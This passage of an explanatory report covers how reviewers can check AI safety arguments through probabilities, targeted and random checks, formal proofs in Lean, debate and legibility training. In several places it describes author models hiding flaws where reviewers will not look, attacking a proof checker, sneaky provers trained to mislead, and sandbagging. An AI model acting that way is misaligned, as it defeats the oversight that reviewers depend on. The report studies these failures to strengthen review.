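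Multiplying the confidence in each step is exactly right when each step depends on the one before. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company promises to take an AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. It must detect the attack within a day (48 per cent confidence), update the safety case within five days (81 per cent) and then withdraw the system within a day (56 per cent). The chance that it does all three is about 22 per cent.

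When separate lines of evidence support one claim, the combined confidence depends on how much they overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby take two lines that each give 49 per cent confidence. If the lines are independent, the combined confidence is 74 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if they cover the same doubts, to 98 per cent, if they cover entirely different ones. For the deployment argument, an outside team's tests would count as a separate line of evidence only to the extent that the team used its own exercises and methods for drawing out the model's abilities.

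### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful check leaves some chance that an argument is unsound. When the argument claims that a risk is tiny, this chance can matter more than the claimed figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

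P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and that the chance of disaster is 1 per cent if it fails. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the chance of disaster is only one in 1,000 if the argument fails, and the overall risk is still about one in a million. Neither result would noticeably change if the report had claimed one in a trillion.

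They consider a failure rate of one in 1,000 optimistic for scientific arguments. One statistical model suggested that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

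The main historical case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more strange matter. A paper central to the safety report used about 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous particle below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported risk.

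The case for the collider's safety turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held, although the argument for it was flawed.

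*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper on the same collider, warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when deciding whether to rule out a global catastrophe. It recommended that one team argue for safety while another looks for flaws.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations, because each can fail separately. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In the deployment argument, the calculations are the scores, and the model is the claim that the exercises represent real attacks. Recomputing every score therefore doesn't show a reviewer whether the exercises are realistic.

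Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a possible flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. To the objection that no argument can remove the possibility of error, they reply that an independent second argument reduces it. For example, a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the others fail. The first was that any tiny black holes would decay at once. The second was that black holes that did not decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and any danger from them would already have shown up with natural ones. The third was that if stable, neutral black holes could quickly consume the Earth, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

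The weakest part of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that almost nobody would know what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the upper limit on the collider's risk as mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This limit is safe, but it may be far above the real risk because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

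For AI, the formula implies that a written argument can do little to support the strictest limits. The sample limit on a mass-casualty event is one in ten million per year. If the yearly risk would be 1 per cent when the argument fails, its chance of failing must be below one in 100,000 to meet that limit. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this from a track record would take about 300,000 similar arguments with no failures. A developer could make more progress by lowering the 1 per cent, for example with safeguards that still work if the argument is wrong.

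### Which steps to check

A reviewer can do much better than random checking by starting with the steps the conclusion depends on. If there are only 25 of these among the 200 steps, checking 20 of them at random finds a single fatal step 80 per cent of the time, and checking all 25 is certain to reach it. Most random checks across the whole argument would fall on steps that don't affect the conclusion. In the physics solutions, most of the false steps behind right answers had no effect on the conclusion either.

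Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much each would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to settle. Their method is for developers, but a reviewer could use it too.

The invented notes on Step 2 of the deployment argument provide an example. They left three conditions in doubt, with chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and a 16.8 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous ability. The table shows what happens if the reviewer confirms one condition and leaves the others as they are:

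| Condition confirmed | Chance that the tests would find the ability | Chance that the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 16.8% |
| The exercises are realistic | 0.24 | 16.0% |
| Amateurs would work without other software | 0.32 | 14.5% |
| The results reflect the model's full ability | 0.48 | 11.5% |

The reviewer should therefore start by asking for all the exercises to be repeated after further training. Confirming that the exercises are realistic would take a lot of expert time and hardly change the answer by itself. Confirming both the model's full ability and the assumption about software would bring the chance down to 4.8 per cent, just under the assumed limit of 5 per cent.

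*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask the developer which parts of its case it thinks are weakest, ideally after forming their own view. According to the review, Google DeepMind's case did not analyze how critical each claim was. It listed defeaters that the company considered important, but did not quantify the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

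Random checks are still useful alongside targeted ones. If reviewers check 20 steps of a 200-step argument and find no errors, they still have little evidence about the other 180, because they chose the 20 for their importance. Checking a few of the remaining steps at random can show whether the reviewers were wrong to think them unimportant.

### An author who knows what the reviewer will check

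These calculations work only if the reviewer's choice of steps is independent of where the errors are. An author who knows which 20 of the 200 steps the reviewer will check can put the weak step among the other 180. The chance of finding it is then zero instead of 10 per cent, and a clean result is no evidence that the rest of the argument is sound.

The checked parts of an argument can end up better than the rest without any intent to deceive. Engineers who know that an auditor always opens the same appendix will probably take the most care over that appendix. A developer who trains an author model against a fixed set of checks may get text that passes those checks but is no better elsewhere. Detection rates measured on ordinary mistakes may also overstate how often checks would catch problems that an author deliberately hides.

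A reviewer can restore much of the value of checking by choosing steps at random after the author has submitted the final text. The steps the conclusion depends on are easy to predict, so it is best to check all of them. If there is time to check only 20 of 25 such steps, choosing them at random prevents the author from knowing which will go unchecked, and gives the reviewer an 80 per cent chance of checking a flawed one. A reviewer who recognises 60 per cent of the errors they check would then catch the flaw 48 per cent of the time. An author who hid one flaw in each of five separate arguments would get all five past the reviewer only about 4 per cent of the time, but an author who needed to succeed only once would have a better than even chance.

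An author can also spread a flaw over many steps. Suppose an argument has ten independent steps, and the author calls each one 99 per cent certain when the evidence supports only 90 per cent. The argument appears to have a 90 per cent chance of being right, but the true figure is 35 per cent. A reviewer who checks one step will find a slight exaggeration that hardly seems worth objecting to.

### Objections to putting numbers on arguments

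Some safety researchers think that calculations like these do more harm than good. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found examples where each of nine methods gave implausible results, but had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

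In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence about whether its designers have dealt with one of them becomes strongly negative. The system's overall safety score falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs it. If the analyst then describes 19 of those hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. Another method still gave 86 per cent confidence that a system was safe with only 0.1 per cent confidence that its hazard list was complete.

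Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check an argument's logic and deal with its defeaters before calculating anything. A claim with strong evidence against it would then fail before averaging could hide its number. Their method also multiplies the result by the confidence that the supporting claims are enough, so a nearly worthless hazard list would bring the total close to zero. This answers the examples but does not show that the method's results are accurate.

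Accuracy depends on the inputs, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more consistent by having several language models act as a panel of experts, and report that the method is reproducible. Graydon and Holloway had already explained that reproducibility is not enough, since a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. They suggest also testing whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The second test would need a large historical record, which is hard to collect because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

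Numbers can also make a weak judgement look rigorous, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to do this. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified. Words can mislead too. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

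*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI risk, argues that people who must decide have no alternative to rough and contested probabilities. Graydon and Holloway reject this as a reason to use an unproven method, because readers may trust the method's output more than an equally uncertain verbal judgement.

The objections are stronger when a developer uses a calculation to claim, say, 95 per cent confidence that a system is safe than when a reviewer uses rough numbers to test whether a claim is too strong. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion was right, a 10 per cent chance that the risk was one in a million would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

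A reviewer can also start from the decision and work out how strong the evidence must be to support it. Graydon and Holloway complain that few methods state what score is high enough to put a system into service. In the deployment argument, a 5 per cent limit on the chance that the model has the dangerous ability requires tests that would find it at least 79 per cent of the time. A reviewer can decide whether the evidence for Step 2 supports a detection rate that high without an exact figure.

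## Can an argument be put in a form that is cheap to check?

A reviewer who checks 20 steps of a 200-step argument must trust the other 180. An author can sometimes avoid this by writing the argument so that a short check covers all of it. The Pratt certificate Claude produced for 474,397,531 worked this way, since anyone can test it with a little arithmetic, however much work it took to find. For longer arguments, researchers have tried formal proof, debate between models, and training models to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check.

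### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a computer checks the proof. For example, the author can define a number *n* as even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, then state that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. To prove this, the author writes *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, which gives *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and a few axioms. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

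Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. A reader only has to trust the checker, even if the author is a model with hidden aims or an unfaithful reasoning trace. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

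In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read. Within about a day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified that it was correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check. A safety reviewer would need that precaution too, because a model trying to get a bad proof accepted might find it easier to attack the checker than to fool it.

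Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The proof is sound, but hardly anyone can follow it yet.

### What a person still has to read

A checker cannot verify that a definition means what its readers think it means. Suppose the author in the small example had mistakenly defined *n* as even if *n* = *k* for some whole number *k*. Every whole number would then count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even.

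The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the statement already in Mathlib, not an easier one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without these checks, an author could assume something equivalent to the conclusion and then "prove" it in a line.

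Two more proofs from the same month show how much can depend on the formal statement. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Both came with Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that "no human mathematician has checked the proof". It also warned that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, which may not capture everything in the paper.

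The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger tables both are sums of a vast number of products, but mathematicians know a fast way to compute the determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for calculations that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, on the blog he shares with William Gasarch (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026)), gives the bound in Anthropic's paper. For large tables with *n* rows, the number of operations is at least

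2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* (log *n*)^(1/3)),

where *c* is some positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*. But it grows very slowly. If *c* were 1, the bound would only reach *n*³ at a table with 134 million rows. Someone who took the theorem to mean that nobody can compute the permanent of a moderately large table would be reading more into it than Lean had checked.

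Fortnow also explains that the theorem does not carry over to ordinary computers, because calculations restricted to adding and multiplying could be much weaker. It therefore does not settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Experts disagree about how much closer it brings an answer. Root.cz reports that Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote after this and related results that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Fortnow wrote in December that readers should not expect AI to settle the question soon. Neither disputes the theorem. A checker can establish whether a statement is proved, but people still have to judge what it implies for other questions.

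A paper and its formal proof can also differ. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Fortnow notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The difference is harmless here because either bound refutes the hypothesis. But if a safety argument had to meet a numerical limit on risk, the bound in the paper could meet the limit when the formally proved bound did not.

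OpenAI arranged for three experts, including both researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, to study the proof of the same result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts stressed that their involvement did not certify it. The day before, AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians, had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees a result first, partly because the company borrows those experts' reputation. The panel would rather see formal proofs, repositories that the company does not control, and information about how the company chose the problems. Information about that choice would also be useful in a safety review, because a developer could prove ten easy properties and leave out the one that matters.

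### Proofs whose authors do not understand them

Aaronson does not yet understand a recent AI proof of a conjecture he co-wrote, but he says he believes it because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone over it and understood it (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). Understanding such a proof can take a lot of work. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also came with a Lean version, but people found its write-up hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues. Her three-hour public lecture still did not reach the part that shows why the construction works.

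STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to this problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee calls the rules experimental. By November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in recent years.

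A video is quick to watch but fairly easy to fake, since an author could read out a script written by a model. Live questions are harder to prepare for. A group of theory faculty has recommended that universities test job candidates with live questions, for example during a blackboard talk, and consider no more than three of their papers from July 2026 onwards.

Both rules mainly test whether someone can explain what the result means and take responsibility for it, rather than whether the proof is correct, which a checker can establish better than an interview. A safety reviewer could likewise ask the engineer who signs a formal proof what exactly the theorem rules out, which definitions it uses, and what could happen in the real system that the theorem does not cover.

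### A true theorem and an overdose

Suppose a manufacturer makes a pump that gives patients a painkiller when they press a button. Its formal model of the pump includes a clock, the button presses and the volume of liquid delivered. The manufacturer proves in Lean that no sequence of presses can make the pump deliver more than 10 millilitres in any hour. The bottles are supposed to contain 1 milligram of the drug per millilitre, and the safe limit is 10 milligrams an hour.

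If a nurse loads a double-strength bottle, the patient receives 20 milligrams in an hour, twice the limit, even though the pump works exactly as the theorem requires. The formal model includes volume but not concentration, so rechecking the proof, even with more kernels, would not reveal the hazard.

The manufacturer could have stated the theorem in milligrams. Lean would then have rejected the proof until the author added a premise about concentration, such as "each millilitre contains at most 1 milligram". The premise would appear in the statement, where a reviewer could ask what stops a nurse from loading the wrong bottle. This gives the reviewer a short list of things to check outside Lean, since the premise could still be false.

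The deployment argument can also be written in Lean. Let *A* be "the model has the dangerous ability" and *F* be "the tests found it". Lean will accept a one-line proof that *A* is false from the assumptions that *A* implies *F* (Step 2) and that *F* is false (Step 1). The proof is valid but adds no support to Step 2. However, Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, so if the developer entered the two assumptions as axioms, a reader could find both on that list. They might be hard to find in a 50-page argument.

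The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Lean's Mathlib library, so Alpöge and Claude could not adjust the statement to suit their proof. Reviewers of safety arguments have no shared library that defines "dangerous ability" or "acceptable risk", so an author model that writes both the definitions and the proof can make the theorem easy by defining the terms loosely. The reviewing body should therefore write the statement itself, or at least agree on it before anyone starts the proof.

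Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. According to NDTV, Claude completed a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, working largely on its own and writing about 13 million lines. Developers may soon be able to prove many more properties of the software around a model, such as the code that controls which files the model can open.

### How debate narrows an argument

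Most claims in a safety argument don't have exact definitions, so a proof checker can't judge them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose a model reports that an AI agent opened 5,200 network connections over 1,024 test runs, and an opposing model disputes the total. The first model must then give separate totals for runs 1 to 512 and runs 513 to 1,024. If the overall total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the first model splits it again. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single run, and the judge settles the dispute over the whole total by reading that run's log. If only one run was miscounted, checking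 one log at random would almost certainly have missed the error.

In the original paper's experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, one honest and one not, chose them.

In the deployment argument, the debaters might disagree about whether the test results reflect the model's full ability. The opponent could narrow this to whether the testers repeated the full set of exercises after further training. In the invented notes on Step 2, they did not, and the judge could confirm this from one line of the log. But a dispute over whether the exercises resemble real attacks may narrow to a question that can't be answered from any record, because the notes mention only two published attacks for comparison. The judge would then have to decide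 which side's reading of those attacks was more convincing.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Halving works only when the opponent can tell which half is wrong. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates with people as debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the false step.

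For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly calculate that the number is not prime, but this calculation does not reveal a factor. The opponent therefore has to guess which range to dispute, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

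Here the opponent could show the judge the quick calculation, but most questions in a safety argument have no such shortcut. If the judge accepts arguments whose flaw nobody can find, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument long and intricate. The judge also cannot reject every argument whose opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, because an opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument with a million steps, and honest debaters would lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

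Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The argument with the flaw spread over ten steps shows why this helps. Its author calls each step 99 per cent certain when the evidence supports only 90 per cent. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to show that some step was false, and possibly none is. An estimator can assign 90 per cent to every step. To defend the conclusion, the prover then has to choose a step and show that 90 per cent is too low, which the evidence does not support.

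The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only under certain assumptions. The most restrictive is stability, which requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities assigned to the steps. For example, if a sound argument has 100 steps, all true and all needed, an estimator who gives each step a probability of 0.99 lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37 per cent. Yet each estimate is wrong by only 0.01, so the prover gains little by disputing any one of them. An argument that needs only any 60 of the 100 steps to hold would be stable, because the same small reductions would hardly affect it.

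The guarantee covers arguments with some redundancy, but not long chains in which every step must hold. Much safety reasoning consists of such chains. A developer could sometimes rewrite a chain as several separate lines of evidence, which would strengthen the argument anyway. The judge must also be right about the smallest claims, and training must produce debaters that play the game well.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They say its developer must also argue that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. None of these claims follows from the mathematics of the debate game.

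### What debate experiments have found

Experiments with language models have mostly used questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers after reading a debate. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges with no help.

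Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. It also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, including mathematics, results against a judge working alone were mixed. This suggests that debate helped largely by giving the judge missing information, which is useful to a safety reviewer with 10,000 pages of logs but less useful for weighing a difficult inference.

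*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found that people judged disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, about 10 per cent better overall with a debate than with one AI adviser.

All these experiments used short source material or well-documented facts, and the researchers knew the right answers. A debater could usually quote something against a false claim. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, which are so long that neither side can find the flaw. A judge may also give way to pressure rather than evidence, as the nine models in *Jagged Judges* did when a persuader kept challenging their verdicts.

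Debate depends on the opponent's willingness to object, because the judge sees only what the debaters raise. If a model with hidden aims argued both sides, its two copies might leave out the same thing.

### Training models to write for a weaker reader

A developer can also train the author model so that its ordinary reasoning is easier to check. The best-known early attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, which used school arithmetic problems. Training involved three roles:

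- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The developer repeats these stages in rounds, so that each new verifier learns from the sneaky prover's latest deceptive solutions. The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, although nobody had trained the model on their judgements. But they became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which the developer would have to keep secure.

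Training the prover to be checkable as well as correct raised its accuracy by only about half as much as training it for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training only for correct answers, however, made the solutions harder for people to check.

A developer could try to avoid the tax by training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form. The rewritten text would help a reviewer check whether the argument is sound, but not search the trace for signs of sandbagging.

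The game also requires solutions labeled as right or wrong, because the verifier needs those labels in training. Most safety arguments have no such labels, so a verifier would have to train on other material, and its skill might not carry over to safety arguments.

### Measuring what a weaker model can use

Prover-verifier games test whether a reader can reject bad reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied the related question of whether a weak model can use a strong model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave two small models progressively longer opening parts of a trace and asked them each time to finish the problem.

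The researchers' main measure, transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the lengths they saw, from the first 2 per cent of the trace to the whole trace. If a weak model started getting a problem right halfway through the trace and stayed right, the trace would score about 0.5. A trace that skipped the important steps and jumped to the answer at the end would score close to zero.

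| Model | Own accuracy | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) | Rank for transfer utility (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most capable and the most concise models produce the least useful traces. Their evidence for the claim about capability is weak. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate models apart from the smaller GPT-OSS, ranked first and third for transfer. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation calculated from the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17.

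Brevity is much more closely linked to transfer utility, but the link is negative, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the two rankings across the 12 models. A weak reader evidently gets more from a trace that spells things out. Length does not fully explain the transfer rankings, which stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The rankings also changed little when the researchers used a different weak model or left out the parts of a trace where the correct answer had already appeared.

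Transfer utility also gave some indication of how well weak model reviewers could verify traces in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for reasoning that relied on facts. A safety argument contains both kinds of reasoning. A small model may be able to follow the inference from test scores to a conclusion, but a clear layout won't help it much in judging a claim about how attackers behave.

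Another limitation for reviewers is that the researchers used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly. A high score therefore means that a trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer, but it does not show that the weaker model would notice a wrong one. The human studies of explanations suggest that a persuasive argument for a false conclusion might also be easy to follow.

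The researchers left out leading commercial models because their providers showed only summaries, so nobody outside the companies can apply this test to those models' full reasoning. It is also unclear whether current training methods encourage useful traces. The reward models that the researchers examined, which score answers during training, did not reliably give higher scores to traces with high transfer utility. Other researchers have trained models on how well their reasoning transfers. According to Roytburg and colleagues, this improved the models' ability, but nobody measured its effect on legibility.

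### Which safety claims each method can reach

The methods help with quite different parts of a safety argument. The table uses claims that might appear in the deployment argument or in a case for the safeguards around the model:

| Claim | Formal proof | Debate | Training for legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software never lets the model open files outside one folder | Can cover every request in the formal model, but not a route that the model omits | An opponent can show a request that gets through, but finding none proves little | Helps an engineer follow the explanation of the code |
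| No log shows the tested model stopping just short of the hidden string | Can cover every log if "just short" has an exact definition | An opponent can quote the log that shows it | Helps if the tested model wrote down its reasons |
| The exercises represent real attacks | Can only include this as an assumption | An opponent can present the best evidence against it, which the judge must weigh | Makes the comparison easier to follow, whether or not it is right |
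| The developer has identified all the major risks | Can only include this as an assumption | An opponent can name a missing risk, if it thinks of one | Does not help with risks that nobody wrote down |

Formal proof is the strongest method for claims about software, where the reviewer can inspect the code and state precisely what it must never do. This gives developers a reason to rely more on safeguards and less on claims about the model's capabilities or goals. If the software keeps the model away from real networks, an error in Step 2 matters less. The reviewer then has to check whether the proved software is the version running, and whether the AI model has a way out that the formal model omits, such as a person copying its output to another machine.

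Debate is more useful for claims about a large body of records, since one quoted line can refute a summary of thousands of pages. The judge can check a successful objection, but a lack of objections supports the claim only to the extent that the opponent is able to find flaws.

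## What do safety-engineering rules demand before an unchecked result is used?

Long before language models existed, engineers had to decide when to rely on unchecked results from software tools. One tool may turn design diagrams into an aircraft's control code, and another may search that code for errors. The standards for aircraft and cars let engineers use a tool's output without rechecking all of it, but engineers must work out what harm an unnoticed error could do and whether anything else would catch it. The answers determine how much evidence they need that the tool works.

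### Tool qualification in aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for software that flies on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools for building and testing that software. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its results to replace work that DO-178C would otherwise require. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, states that a tool needs qualification if developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process, unless someone independently verifies its output. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, usually need no qualification because developers test the finished software.

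Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from 1, the strictest, to 5. The level depends on what the tool does and on how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be, from A (most serious) to D. The table follows the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator:

| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
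|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Does one check, which developers also use to justify skipping others | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Does one check, and developers rely on it for that check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, and a TQL-5 tool must meet 14. At TQL-5, developers need no evidence of how the tool was built. The rules are lighter for checking tools because these can miss an error but cannot put one into the software. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the middle row is stricter than the bottom one because DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and using one tool's result to skip another check removes a chance to catch an error.

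These rules cover software, but the same reasoning applies to safety arguments. A model that writes text for the argument is like a tool in the top row if nobody reviews that text. A model that reviews the argument belongs in the bottom row while people still do their own review, and in the middle row once they skip some of that review because of its verdict.

### Tool confidence in cars

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers evaluate each use of each tool. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe the process. Engineers ask whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product, and whether it could leave such a fault undetected. If both answers are no, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they list the ways the tool could fail and estimate how likely other measures are to prevent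 or detect each failure. This gives a tool confidence level (TCL), using the definitions in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*:

| Confidence that something will prevent or detect the error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Anything less | TCL3 | Required |

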